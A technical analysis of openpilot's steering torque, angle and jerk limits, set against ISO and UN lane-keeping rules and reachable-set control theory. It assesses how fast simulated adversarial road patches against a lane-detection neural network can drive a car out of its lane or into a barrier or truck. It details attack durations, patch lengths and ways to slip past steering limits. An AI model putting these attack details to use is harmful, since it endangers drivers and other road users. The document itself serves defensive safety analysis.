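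The same steering torque can produce different lateral acceleration in different cars. comma.ai's settings give the 2017–19 Corolla a mass of 2,860 lb (about 1,300 kg) and a steering ratio of 18.27, and the Highlander of the same years 4,516 lb (about 2,050 kg) and 16.0. If the two cars were otherwise identical, the same column torque would give the Corolla 1.8 times as much lateral acceleration as the Highlander. comma.ai also has to scale the torque reported by the EPS differently for different models, using a factor of 88 for the older Corolla, 73 for most Toyotas and 66 for the Prius. A limit of 1,500 units therefore applies to a number in a message and doesn't correspond to a fixed torque in newton metres.

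Speed doesn't appear in the balance above, but in practice it changes the result. The EPS may turn the same request into a different torque at a different speed, and *commaSteeringControl* reports that on some cars the relation between request and lateral acceleration is non-linear and depends on speed. On many cars, the EPS also smooths the request before acting on it. On a few models, comma.ai says the steering behaves "dramatically" differently between cars with different versions of the EPS firmware.

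The road's sideways slope also contributes lateral acceleration, about 0.06 × 9.81 = 0.6 m/s² for a slope of 6 per cent. This helps the car turn downhill and opposes turning uphill, so a patch that pulls the car towards the lower edge of the road needs less steering torque.

openpilot handles these differences by learning from each car. While driving, it fits a straight line to the torque requests and the lateral accelerations that followed, after correcting for gravity, and adds a term for friction. That gives the controller the right amount of torque for a bend. The panda makes no such conversion. Its torque check contains no limit on lateral acceleration at all, so the 3 m/s² in ISO 11270 holds on a torque-steered car only if someone has chosen a suitable maximum torque for that model.

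Choosing the torque limit is a compromise. *Subaru*, a proposed change to openpilot's code, reports that some Subarus had a maximum of 2,047 units in 2022, which openpilot judged too high and cut to 1,100 and then 1,000. The contributor calls the reduced values "far too low" and reports that the cars can no longer handle ordinary highway curves. This account comes from a single contributor who is arguing for more torque. But halving the torque should roughly halve the lateral acceleration the car can sustain, both during an attack and on a real bend.

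A car's response can also be slower than the limits allow. In 2026 comma.ai introduced a scripted test that makes a car weave on a straight, level road and compares its motion with the command. At 30 mph, when the commanded lateral acceleration swung by 1 m/s² either way every two seconds, a Tesla Model Y followed the command closely, but limits on the steering rate kept a Kia EV6 from doing so. The command's jerk peaked at about 3.1 m/s³, well below the 5 m/s³ that UNECE and ISO allow. An attack on that Kia would therefore build up more slowly than the standards allow.

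### Limits for cars steered by angle

Some newer cars take an angle instead of a torque. A 2023 Toyota RAV4 is one of them. comma.ai's 2024 code limited how much the requested angle could change in one message, with a smaller step at higher speed: 0.3° up to 18 km/h, falling steadily to 0.15° at 90 km/h and above. The car receives 50 such messages a second. The formula for lateral acceleration from the first section converts these steps into jerk:

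| Speed | Permitted steering rate | Resulting lateral jerk, ignoring tyre slip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 15°/s | 0.2 m/s³ |
| 54 km/h | 11°/s | 1.1 m/s³ |
| 90 km/h | 7.5°/s | 2.1 m/s³ |
| 126 km/h | 7.5°/s | 4.2 m/s³ |

The permitted steering steps shrink as speed rises, but not enough to offset the effect of speed, so a car may swerve far more abruptly on a motorway than in a town. Tyre slip reduces the difference. comma.ai puts the actual jerk at 75 mph (121 km/h) at about 2.0 m/s³, roughly half what the simple formula gives. It calculated that if the looser low-speed limit applied at that speed, the jerk would be 4.0 m/s³ when steering away from centre and 4.9 m/s³ when returning. Both are below the 5 m/s³ limit, and comma.ai noted that Toyota's EPS is stricter still.

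Tyre slip enters through a vehicle model that openpilot uses in several places. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* contains its equations, which take the steering angle, the speed and the road's sideways slope as inputs. On a level road, their solution for a steady turn is

a = v² × θ / [n × w × (1 + K × v²)],

with the same symbols as before. K combines the car's mass, the stiffness of its front and rear tyres and the position of its centre of gravity. For most cars K is positive, so a fast car turns less sharply than its steering angle alone would suggest.

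In 2025 comma.ai began to calculate the angle limits from this kind of model. In *openpilot 0.9.9*, it announced the same maximum lateral acceleration and jerk at all speeds, first for the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, and said it would extend this to the newer RAV4, Fords and Nissans. The panda inverts the formula to calculate the largest permitted angle and the largest permitted change per message at the car's current speed.

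The scheme allows for road bank. Engineers tilt fast bends inwards, so a car can turn harder there than its passengers feel, but the panda has no measurement of the slope. The 2025 code therefore assumed an average bank of 6 per cent and added the resulting 0.6 m/s² to the ISO figure of 3 m/s², giving a limit of about 3.6 m/s². The allowance also applies on flat roads, where an attacker could use it to make the car turn about a fifth harder than ISO 11270 permits. For jerk, comma.ai started from 3 m/s³ and added the same allowance, which gives about 3.6 m/s³ and stays below the standard's limit.

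The new scheme permits more jerk at high speed and far more at low speed. At 75 mph, the limit would rise from about 2.0 to 3.6 m/s³. On a 2023 RAV4 at 36 km/h, the older limits allowed about 0.6 m/s³, and the new scheme would allow six times as much unless Toyota's EPS prevented it. Steering through tight bends would improve, but an attack could develop much faster on local roads, where lane margins are smallest.

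Fords take a third kind of request, the curvature of the path. The 2024 code capped it at 0.02 per metre, equivalent to a bend of 50 m radius. Above 36 km/h, the request could differ from the car's measured curvature by no more than 0.002 per metre, or 1.25 m/s² of lateral acceleration at 90 km/h. But as the car begins to turn, the measured curvature and the permitted request rise together, so the rule slows a false turn without stopping it. The code also checked that two separate speed readings agreed to within 2 m/s, to guard against false speeds that would make the limits too loose.

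### Excessive actuation and the rules for forks

comma.ai has added a check on how the car actually moves. A car might turn much harder than expected because someone entered the wrong limits for that model, and the panda's torque check wouldn't notice. The "excessive actuation" check in openpilot's 2025 code multiplied the car's speed by its rate of turn to find the lateral acceleration, then subtracted the effect of road bank. If the result stayed above 6 m/s² for a quarter of a second while openpilot was steering and the driver was not, openpilot disengaged and did not allow the driver to switch it back on. A similar test covered acceleration and braking.

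The threshold is twice the ISO limit, so a misdirection attack on a car with properly chosen limits should never reach it. The check is therefore useful mainly for finding cars whose limits are badly chosen. It also runs on the windscreen device, whereas comma.ai puts safety-critical functions in the panda.

Anyone may publish a modified version of openpilot, known as a fork. *Safety* forbids forks from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the excessive actuation checks. A fork that changes the panda's safety code must keep the full set of safety tests, write new tests for whatever it changes, and give up the openpilot name. A ban from comma.ai's servers can't stop an owner from compiling and installing altered firmware.

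Even a fork that follows the rules may treat an override differently. *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, from sunnypilot, one of the larger forks, bars developers from keeping automatic speed control active when the driver brakes and from restarting it when the driver releases the pedal. Both rules apply only to speed control. sunnypilot also has a setting that keeps automatic steering on during braking. A driver who has chosen it cannot end a misdirection attack with the brake pedal and has to turn the wheel or switch off automatic steering instead.

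### The 0.9-second figure

*Safety* does not show how comma.ai used the ISO limits to calculate that 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation moves the car 1 m sideways. The result depends on how quickly one assumes lateral acceleration builds up.

The cars discussed here should take longer than 0.9 seconds to move the first metre from a straight path, because they can't reach full lateral acceleration in that time. A Toyota's torque request needs a full second to reach its maximum, and an angle-steered car limited to 3.6 m/s³ of jerk needs a second to reach 3.6 m/s². The 0.9-second figure is therefore better read as the limit of what the standards permit than as a prediction for a particular car. A car already turning when the attack begins has less time.

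comma.ai does not state how long it expects a driver's reaction to take or how wide a lane it has in mind, and without those two numbers the 0.9 seconds cannot show that the driver has time to react safely.

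## How far a car can move within the limits

A car that starts parallel to its lane and accelerates sideways at a constant rate a moves

y = ½ × a × t²

in t seconds. At 3 m/s², the highest lateral acceleration that UN Regulation No. 79 and ISO 11270 allow, that is 1.5 m in the first second, twice the margin on a US highway. A real car covers less, because its lateral acceleration takes time to build up. How much less depends on how one reads the jerk limit.

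### Distance on a straight road

The calculation below compares three ways for the acceleration to build up:

- *Immediate:* the car has 3 m/s² from the first instant, as if there were no jerk limit.
- *Steady ramp:* the acceleration rises at 5 m/s³ and reaches 3 m/s² after 0.6 s. The car moves (5/6) × t³ during the ramp, which comes to 0.18 m, and is then drifting at 0.9 m/s.
- *Half-second average:* the acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s², stays there for half a second and then jumps to 3 m/s². This is the fastest motion that satisfies a jerk limit averaged over half a second.

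The times are calculated from the limits alone, not measured. They assume that the car travels at constant speed and starts in the centre of its lane.

| Build-up | 0.285 m (local road margin) | 0.735 m (highway margin) | 1 m | Distance after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.44 s | 0.70 s | 0.82 s | 9.4 m |
| Half-second average | 0.48 s | 0.76 s | 0.88 s | 8.8 m |
| Steady ramp | 0.70 s | 0.98 s | 1.10 s | 7.3 m |

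comma.ai's figure of 0.9 s for the first metre, given in *Safety*, fits the half-second average. An immediate start would round to 0.8 s and a steady ramp to 1.1 s. comma.ai therefore probably worked from the averaged rule.

ISO 11270 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2014) may permit even the immediate start. Under the standard, lateral acceleration "shall not exceed" its maximum, but the averaged jerk only "should be limited". In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

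Sato and colleagues assumed that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. In that time, even the steady ramp moves the car 7.3 m sideways, the width of two 12-foot US lanes, and leaves it drifting at 6.6 m/s. The legal maximum therefore gives no protection on a straight road if the driver reacts that slowly.

The table slightly overstates the time available because it treats the car as a point. A turning car is angled towards the lane line, so its front corner crosses first. If the front bumper is 2.3 m ahead of the car's centre, a steady ramp at 108 km/h brings that corner to the highway line after about 0.91 s instead of 0.98 s.

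Time to line crossing is a common measure of danger, but its simplest estimate is too long when the car's sideways speed is rising. ISO 11270 gives this estimate as the remaining distance divided by the current sideways speed. On the steady ramp, after 0.6 s, the car has 0.555 m left and is drifting at 0.9 m/s, so the estimate is 0.62 s. The car actually crosses in 0.38 s. A warning based on this estimate would therefore come late in an attack.

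An attack can succeed before the driver reacts without reaching the legal maximum of 3 m/s². In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), an early version of the road-patch study, a simulated car moved 0.745 m within 1.3 s. A constant lateral acceleration of 0.88 m/s², less than a third of the maximum, would move the car the same distance in that time.

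### Stopping the drift

A recoverable attack also has to leave the driver room to stop the drift. Suppose the attack produces a constant lateral acceleration A, the driver responds after τ seconds, and the car then accelerates back towards the lane centre at b. The car drifts ½Aτ² before the response and A²τ²/(2b) after it, for a total of

½ × A × τ² × (1 + A/b).

If the driver corrects as hard as the attack pushed, the car moves as far sideways after the driver responds as it did before. If both accelerations are 3 m/s², the driver has to respond within 0.50 s to stay in a highway lane. The driver has 0.56 s with the half-second average and 0.78 s with the steady ramp.

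The stopping-distance term is standard in research on automatic lane keeping. *Intersection-Traffic Control of Autonomous Vehicles using Newton-Raphson Flows and Barrier Functions* (2020) adds it to the car's distance from the lane centre and requires the sum to stay below a maximum. In one simulation, a car that started at 20° to its lane strayed about 1.6 m without this rule and about 0.27 m with it. *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2020) and *Control Density Function for Robust Safety and Convergence* (2024) use the same expression. But these controllers need the car's true position in the lane, which a misdirection attack falsifies. A driver looking at the road can judge that position independently.

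Setting the total distance equal to the margin m and solving for A gives the strictest limit an attack must face to be recoverable:

A = (b/2) × [√(1 + 8m/(bτ²)) − 1].

The table applies this formula with b = 3 m/s². It also gives the tightest bend that lane keeping could follow under the same limit.

| Reaction time | Highway limit | Tightest bend at 108 km/h | Local road limit | Tightest bend at 54 km/h |
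|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.0 m/s² | 300 m | 1.5 m/s² | 150 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.1 m/s² | 830 m | 0.49 m/s² | 460 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.55 m/s² | 1,600 m | 0.23 m/s² | 960 m |
| 2.0 s | 0.33 m/s² | 2,700 m | 0.14 m/s² | 1,700 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.22 m/s² | 4,100 m | 0.09 m/s² | 2,500 m |

Reaction time affects the limit far more than how hard the driver steers. Doubling the correction to 6 m/s² raises the highway limit for a 2.5-second reaction only from 0.22 to 0.23 m/s². Even stopping the car's sideways motion instantly would raise it only to 0.24 m/s². *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* assumes a car 6 feet wide in a 12-foot lane. This leaves a wider margin of 0.9 m on each side, which raises the limit from 0.22 to 0.26 m/s².

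These limits are still generous because the formula assumes the driver's correction reaches full strength at once. If the correction takes 0.4 s to build up, the effect is roughly the same as responding 0.2 s later, and the limit for a one-second reaction falls from 1.1 to about 0.8 m/s².

Braking alone is a poor correction. On most openpilot cars, braking ends the false steering, but the car is already pointing out of its lane and, with the wheels straight, keeps going that way until it stops. A car with sideways speed u, forward speed v and braking deceleration d moves a further u × v/(2d) sideways. For a drift of 0.5 m/s at 108 km/h and hard braking at 8 m/s², that is 0.94 m, which is more than the highway margin. Steering back with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² stops the same drift in 4 cm.

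Simulated drivers have done better than the arithmetic predicts for an attack at full strength. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes attacks on the software's target curvature, with the driver as the only safeguard. Drivers who reacted after 1.0 s prevented 77.5 per cent of the bad outcomes. The rate fell to 48.3 per cent for reactions at 2.5 s and 40 per cent at 3.5 s. It rose slightly between 1.5 and 2.0 s and again between 2.5 and 3.0 s, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

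At 3 m/s², by contrast, the formula predicts that a driver who takes a full second to react always leaves the lane. The two results are compatible because the simulations count accidents, and a car can leave its lane without hitting anything. The simulated attacks may also have produced less than 3 m/s². The overall decline as reaction time increases agrees with the formula.

### The cost in bends

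Lane keeping has to follow bends, so a lower limit gives the driver more time to react in an attack but makes the system useless on more roads.

At 108 km/h, a system held to the 2.5-second limit of 0.22 m/s² could not follow a bend with a radius below about 4,100 m. Under ISO 11270, a road counts as straight if its radius exceeds 5,000 m. The system could therefore follow little more than straight road, and the driver would have to steer through nearly every bend.

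The one-second limit of 1.1 m/s² is more practical, since it allows bends with radii down to about 830 m. Many motorway bends are gentler than that, but junctions and hilly sections often have tighter ones. Slowing to 72 km/h reduces the minimum radius to 370 m.

A carmaker could not get approval under UN Regulation No. 79 for the 0.22 m/s² limit at motorway speed, because the regulation requires lane keeping to be capable of at least 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h. At exactly 0.8 m/s², a driver has to respond within 1.2 s to stay in a highway lane. If the car exceeds its declared value by the 0.3 m/s² that the 2018 text allows, the driver has 1.0 s.

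Pressure to change the rules has mostly been for higher limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European electromobility association AVERE proposed in 2020 a limit of 4 m/s² for cars at up to 60 km/h, falling steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, provided there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4 °C. At 60 km/h, this would have reduced the radius of the tightest bend a car could follow from about 93 to 69 m, and the shortest time to leave a local-road lane from 0.44 to 0.38 s. The UN working group remained divided that year, and according to GlobalAutoRegs the Dutch expert opposed a revised version in 2021.

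A tighter jerk limit costs less in bends than a tighter acceleration limit, because it restricts how fast a car may enter a bend and not how sharp the bend may be. Suppose the lateral acceleration rises at a constant rate J until the driver responds. The attack is recoverable if

J × τ³/6 + J² × τ⁴/(8b) < m.

With b = 3 m/s² and a one-second reaction, J can be as high as 2.65 m/s³ on a highway. The car could then follow a bend of 300 m radius at 108 km/h, as long as the bend tightened gradually enough. Under an acceleration limit that gives the same driver the same protection, the tightest bend it could follow at that speed would have a radius of 830 m.

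This advantage shrinks when the driver reacts slowly. If the driver needs 2.5 s to react, the jerk limit must be 0.24 m/s³. The car would then take 8 seconds, or about 245 m of road at 108 km/h, to reach a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², which is more gradual than the start of most real bends.

openpilot's Toyota limits fall in the range where the jerk matters. If full torque on a particular Toyota produces exactly 3 m/s², the old rule of 1.5 s from zero to full torque gives a jerk of 2 m/s³, and the driver has until 1.12 s to respond. Under the newer 1.0-second rule the jerk is 3 m/s³ and the driver has 0.95 s. comma.ai's change thus moved a driver who takes one second from just inside the lane to just outside it. Friction, delay in the steering motor and the model's actual torque response would all shift these figures, but the loss of about 0.17 s gives an idea of the price.

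### Attacks in a bend

On a bend, the lane curves away from a car that stops turning. If a left-hand bend requires a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² and an attack makes the car steer right at 3 m/s², the car accelerates away from the lane centre at 2 + 3 = 5 m/s². Without any steering delay, it would leave a highway lane in 0.54 s, compared with 0.70 s on a straight road.

The attack can also succeed without turning the wheel the wrong way. A patch that hides the bend and shows a straight lane makes the steering return to centre. The car then accelerates towards the outside of the bend at 2 m/s² relative to the lane and crosses the line after 0.86 s. Even a driver who pulls the car into the bend at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity, has to respond within 0.66 s to keep it from crossing.

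No upper limit on steering can prevent an attack that keeps the car from turning at a bend, since zero torque or zero angle satisfies every such limit. A safeguard would have to require a minimum amount of steering, and to do that it would need to detect where the bend is.

An attack is least effective when it steers the car too far into the bend. The car already needs 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration to follow the lane, so a 3 m/s² limit leaves only 1 m/s² to pull it inwards, and the car takes 1.2 s to cross the inner line.

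How much worse a bend makes an attack depends on how quickly the steering can change. If jerk is limited to 5 m/s³ throughout, changing the lateral acceleration from 2 m/s² left to 3 m/s² right takes one second, and the car crosses the outer highway line after 0.96 s, almost the same as the 0.98 s on a straight road. But limits often let steering decrease faster than it builds up. For instance, openpilot's panda lets a torque request drop to zero at any rate. If the steering dropped to zero instantly and then built up to the right at 5 m/s³, the car would cross the line in 0.68 s.

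### Limits that no attack can get around

Control engineers have studied a more ambitious use of limits: choosing them so that no attack, however clever or long, can bring a machine into a dangerous state. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, set out a method for linear systems. They describe the machine by a list of numbers x, its state, which changes at each time step according to

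x(next) = F × x + G × u.

The matrix F determines how the state changes without input, and the matrix G determines how the inputs u affect it. For a car, the state might be its position in the lane and its sideways speed, and the input might be the steering. Each input has a maximum size. The *reachable set* contains every state that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce, over any length of time. If this set contains no dangerous state, the machine is safe whether the attacker has falsified a sensor, a command or the controller itself.

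Calculating the reachable set exactly is intractable, so Kafash and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as the state. They then lower the input limits until the ellipsoid just touches the dangerous region without entering it. Limits of zero would be safe but useless, so they look for the largest limits that keep the ellipsoid out of that region. An ellipsoid that stays out proves the system is safe, but an overlap doesn't prove it unsafe, because the points in the overlap may be unreachable.

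One test of the method used a simulated platoon of three vehicles travelling at 60 km/h, one metre apart, with an attacker injecting false acceleration commands. The original limits on those commands were between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s², and the attack caused a crash. The method lowered the limits to about 0.2 m/s², so that no permitted command could cause a crash. The lower limits also made the vehicles take longer to reach the desired speed, much as tighter limits in lane keeping leave the car unable to follow some bends.

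Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues developed the idea further in *DARIA* (2020), using a platoon of four vehicles travelling two metres apart at 30 m/s. The attacker adds acceleration commands to the first and last vehicles and tries to make the middle two collide. With a limit of 4 m/s², braking the first vehicle and accelerating the last at full strength causes a crash in 2 seconds. At 2.3 m/s² this simple attack fails, but an optimiser found a sequence of accelerating and braking that sets up a growing oscillation and crashes the vehicles after 8 seconds. Giraldo and colleagues could prove the platoon safe only when the limit was lowered to 1.58 m/s².

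Their result is a reason to test a limit with more than one obvious attack. On a straight road with no response from the driver, though, a constant push at full strength moves the car out of the lane fastest, since any reversal would slow the drift. Alternating pushes become a concern once the driver is steering too. A patch that pulled the car first left and then right could add to the driver's correction and send the car out of the lane on the other side. The attacker would have to guess the timing, because a printed patch can't react to the driver.

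### Why the guarantee fails for steering

Lane keeping meets some of the method's assumptions. The panda and the electric power steering enforce their limits outside the software that the false lane lines mislead, so the attacker can't exceed them. A linear model also describes a car reasonably well at a fixed speed and small angles.

A car has no natural tendency to return to the centre of its lane. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual equations, which track the car's distance from the lane centre, sideways speed, angle to the lane and rate of turn. The tyres damp the sideways speed and the rate of turn, but nothing damps the angle or the distance. If the wheels stay slightly turned, the angle keeps growing, and the distance grows even faster.

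Reduced to position and sideways speed, with time steps of length Δ, the car's own motion is

F = [1 Δ; 0 1].

At each step, position increases by speed times Δ, and speed stays the same. Kafash and colleagues point out that the reachable set is infinite if the system is unstable, and may also be infinite in borderline cases, depending on the structure of F. Steering is a borderline case in which the set is infinite, so an attacker with enough time can move the car any distance under any limit above zero. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) states that, conversely, bounded inputs guarantee a bounded long-run reachable set if the system's natural motions all die out.

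Under a constant lateral acceleration A, a car crosses a margin m to the lane line in √(2m/A), so cutting the limit by a factor of a hundred makes the attack only ten times slower. At 0.1 m/s² the car crosses a highway line after 3.8 s, and at 0.01 m/s² after 12 s. A steering limit can therefore guarantee safety only for a stated time, and the reaction-time formula uses it this way.

The platoon avoids this problem because each vehicle has a separate distance controller that the attacker can't tamper with, and this controller keeps returning the gaps to two metres. Lane keeping has an equivalent function that steers the car back to the lane centre, but a misdirection attack corrupts that function.

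Even a limit of zero would not be safe on every road, because a car that receives no steering input leaves its lane in a bend. Giraldo and colleagues argue that a safe set of limits always exists, but their argument does not apply in bends because it relies on a machine that starts in a safe state staying there without input. Xu and colleagues treat the bend as an outside disturbance and design a controller that can cope with it, but they assume that the controller has correct information about the lane.

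Their steering limit also serves a different purpose. They suggest limiting the front wheels to two or three degrees at highway speeds. By the simple formula, two degrees on a 2017 RAV4 at 108 km/h would require a lateral acceleration of nearly 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A limit of 3 m/s² corresponds to about half a degree at that speed.

### What a trusted input or sensor could add

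A guarantee becomes possible again if someone the attacker can't influence also controls the car. In *Sampling based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers*, Garg, Cardenas and Sanfelice (2021) divide a system's inputs into vulnerable and secure ones. They look for limits on the vulnerable inputs and a set of starting states that together ensure the secure inputs can always keep the system safe. Their algorithm checks this at a finite number of points on the boundary of the safe region and allows for what might happen between them.

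In lane keeping, the camera-based command is the vulnerable input and the driver's steering is the secure one. If the driver could respond instantly, the car could stay in its lane indefinitely at any limit below the driver's strength. Garg and colleagues' secure input responds instantly because it depends on the system's current state. A driver, however, responds to the state a second or two earlier, and this delay lowers the acceptable highway limit to 1.1 or 0.22 m/s².

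A second automatic controller would react faster. *Plug-and-Play Secondary Control for Safety of LTI Systems under Attacks* (Lin, Chong and Murguia, 2022) leaves the existing controller in place and adds another that uses only a few sensors protected from attack. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) extends the approach to some nonlinear systems and allows for attacks that grow stronger as the system moves further from its normal state.

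In a car, the second controller would need a source of lane position other than the camera, because wheel speed and steering angle would not be enough. ISO 11270 mentions satellite positioning and magnetic nails in the road as possible ways to find a lane boundary. Either would let a limiter compare the steering with the real bend in the road, provided the position was accurate to a few tens of centimetres.

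Giraldo and colleagues propose a refinement in which limits stay loose while the system is far from danger and tighten as it gets closer. In lane keeping, this could allow normal steering in bends but restrict steering near the line. This approach also requires a trustworthy measurement of the distance to the line. If that measurement came from the deceived camera, the limits would stay loose while the car left its lane.

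## Simulated road-patch attacks on a steering-limited car

In a paper presented at USENIX Security in August 2021, Sato and colleagues simulated road-patch attacks on a car whose steering angle could change only gradually. The car ran openpilot 0.7.0. comma.ai has since replaced that version's neural network and steering controller, so the success rates no longer describe current versions. The times to lane departure are still useful because they depend largely on how fast the steering is allowed to turn.

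### Eighty attacks on recorded drives

Sato and colleagues used comma2k19, a public collection of more than 33 hours of driving between San Jose and San Francisco in a 2017 Toyota RAV4. They chose 40 ten-second clips with no traffic close ahead, half from highways and half from local roads. They simulated one attack to the left and one to the right for each clip, which gave 80 scenarios.

A recording shows the road only from the path the car took. To simulate the car leaving that path, Sato and colleagues inserted the patch into an image, ran openpilot on it and calculated where the resulting steering would take the car. They then shifted and rotated the next recorded image to match the new position, and repeated this to the end of the clip. The patch was a grey rectangle with a dirt-like pattern, 5.4 m wide and up to 36 m long, and it began 7 m ahead of the car.

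Depending on how faint the pattern was, between 97.5 and 100 per cent of attacks moved the car further than the margin for its type of road within 2.5 seconds. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. Sato and colleagues measured the distance from the path the car would have followed without the patch, so a car already off-centre would have crossed the actual lane line somewhat sooner or later than these times.

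Attacks took 0.94 seconds on openpilot 0.6.6 and 0.92 seconds on version 0.5.9, although the two versions' neural networks differ greatly in size and design. Attacks succeeded 90 per cent of the time on version 0.6.6 and 100 per cent of the time on 0.5.9. The similar times suggest that the steering limit, more than the network, determined how long an attack took.

A test with a printed patch on a 1:12 scale model of a road supports the same conclusion. Across a range of lighting conditions and camera positions, openpilot requested 20 to 26° of steering to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. At the permitted rate, the steering wheel takes almost a second to turn 24°. The requested steering therefore exceeded what the car could deliver during most or all of an attack.

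### What 0.25° per step permits

The simulation limited steering-wheel rotation to 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, or 25° a second. Sato and colleagues cite Tinkla, a project for modifying Teslas, as the source of this figure, which may explain why they limited an angle on a car that openpilot steers by torque. They mention no maximum torque or lateral acceleration in their account of the steering step.

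The RAV4's steering ratio of 16.9 and wheelbase of 2.65 m convert the steering rate into lateral jerk:

J = v² × 0.436 / (16.9 × 2.65) ≈ 0.0097 × v²,

where 0.436 is 25° in radians and v is the speed in metres per second. The table applies this formula to a car that starts straight and centred, with no response from the driver and no cap on lateral acceleration.

| Speed | Lateral jerk | Time to reach 3 m/s² | Shortest time to a local-road line (0.285 m) | Shortest time to a highway line (0.735 m) |
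|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.0 m/s³ | 3.1 s | 1.21 s | 1.65 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 2.2 m/s³ | 1.4 s | 0.92 s | 1.26 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 3.9 m/s³ | 0.77 s | 0.76 s | 1.04 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 6.1 m/s³ | 0.49 s | 0.65 s | 0.90 s |
| 29 m/s (104 km/h) | 8.2 m/s³ | 0.37 s | 0.59 s | 0.81 s |

The modelled steering rate limit keeps jerk below the ISO 11270 limit of 5 m/s³ at speeds up to about 82 km/h, but allows higher jerk at higher speeds. At 104 km/h, a car steering at the full modelled rate would reach the highway line with a lateral acceleration of 6.7 m/s², more than twice the ISO maximum.

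The formula ignores tyre slip, as did the motion model Sato and colleagues used for the 80 scenarios. comma.ai's figures for a newer RAV4 suggest that slip would reduce the jerk to roughly 4.8 m/s³ at 29 m/s and 2.9 m/s³ at 20 m/s, if the older car behaves similarly. The simulated cars therefore probably left their lanes somewhat faster than real ones would have, especially on highways.

### Why the attack has to persist

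The 0.3 mm of sideways movement that Sato and colleagues give for one corrupted image at 45 mph is an upper bound. The steering angle builds up over the 50 milliseconds before the next image, so the RAV4 would move less than 0.1 mm. If the next image is correct, openpilot turns the wheel back, but the car keeps drifting at about 1 cm a second until normal lane keeping corrects it.

But the car's sideways movement grows with the cube of the time, so ten corrupted images in a row move it a thousand times as far as one, or about 8 cm. At the permitted steering rate, a car at 20 m/s needs about 15 images to reach a local-road line, and a car at 29 m/s needs about 16 to reach a highway line.

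The attack can stop earlier than that, because the limit also slows the correction. Suppose a patch turns the wheel at the full rate for a time t and openpilot then turns it back at the same rate. By the time the wheel is straight again, the car has moved

J × t³,

which is six times as far as it had moved when the false images stopped. An attack lasting 0.45 seconds, or nine images, is then enough to carry a car over a highway line at 29 m/s. On a local road at 20 m/s, 0.42 seconds is enough. A limit that allowed the steering to return to centre faster than it could turn away would remove part of this advantage, and openpilot's torque limits for Toyotas do allow that.

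Sato and colleagues shortened the patch to measure how long it must be to sustain the attack. They also tried two simpler attacks over the same area. One used a patch optimised for a single image, with random shifts and rotations to make it more robust, but without calculating how the car's turning would change later images. The other used a straight white line painted across the lane, and they tried every combination of end points to find the most effective position.

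| Length of the altered area | Patch planned over many images | Patch planned for one image | Painted white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The single-image results are upper limits because Sato and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of several images and kept the best. Even so, none succeeded at 12 m. A patch that works well from one position loses its effect as the car turns, and the steering limit prevents the car from moving far enough before then.

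At 29 m/s, a car starting 7 m before a 12 m patch passes its far end after 0.66 seconds. The car cannot reach the highway line in that time, but 0.45 seconds is enough to give it the sideways motion to cross the line after the patch. This may be why the shortest patches still worked in two thirds of the scenarios. With a 36 m patch, the car passes the far end after about 1.5 seconds, which is more time than the attack needs.

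Attacks that used less material also took longer, which could give a driver more time to respond. When altered sections covered about half of the 36 m area, 93.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the average time rose from 0.89 to 1.28 seconds. With 40 per cent covered, the success rate fell to 76.3 per cent and the average time rose to 1.63 seconds.

The attack can succeed even if the car doesn't follow the planned path exactly. Sato and colleagues added random position errors that put the car about 1 m, on average, from its planned position, and 95 per cent of attacks still succeeded. They also varied the car's starting position across the lane. The success rate was lowest, at 88 per cent, when the car started almost at the right-hand edge, so habitually keeping to one side gives a driver little protection.

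### Runs into a barrier and a truck

Synthesised images become distorted as the simulated car moves away from its recorded path. Sato and colleagues therefore also connected openpilot 0.6.6 to LGSVL, a driving simulator that draws a new image for each position and models the grip between tyres and road. openpilot controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed steady. The patch was 70 m long.

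On a simulated highway with a 3.6 m lane, the car travelled at 29 m/s past a concrete barrier on its left. On a simulated local road with a 2.7 m lane, it travelled at 20 m/s towards a truck in the opposite lane. Each scenario was run from 18 starting positions, and the car hit the barrier or the truck in every run with the patch. Without the patch, it strayed at most 2 cm on average.

| Scenario | Average greatest deviation | Average time | Steady jerk that would give this distance and time |
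|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 29 m/s | 0.76 m | 0.97 s | 5.0 m/s³ |
| Local road, 20 m/s | 0.55 m | 1.36 s | 1.3 m/s³ |

The last column makes the simplifying assumption that lateral acceleration rose at a constant rate. By this estimate, the local-road attack produced only about a third of the 3.9 m/s³ of lateral jerk that the steering limit allowed at that speed, and the car's lateral acceleration would have been 1.8 m/s² at impact. An attack can therefore steer a car into an oncoming truck while staying well inside both ISO limits.

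The highway attack used far more of the steering that the limits allowed. If tyre slip reduced the limit from 8.2 m/s³ to 4.8 m/s³, the car could reach the highway line in 0.97 seconds, which matches the time in the simulator. The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the attack steering the car about as fast as it could.

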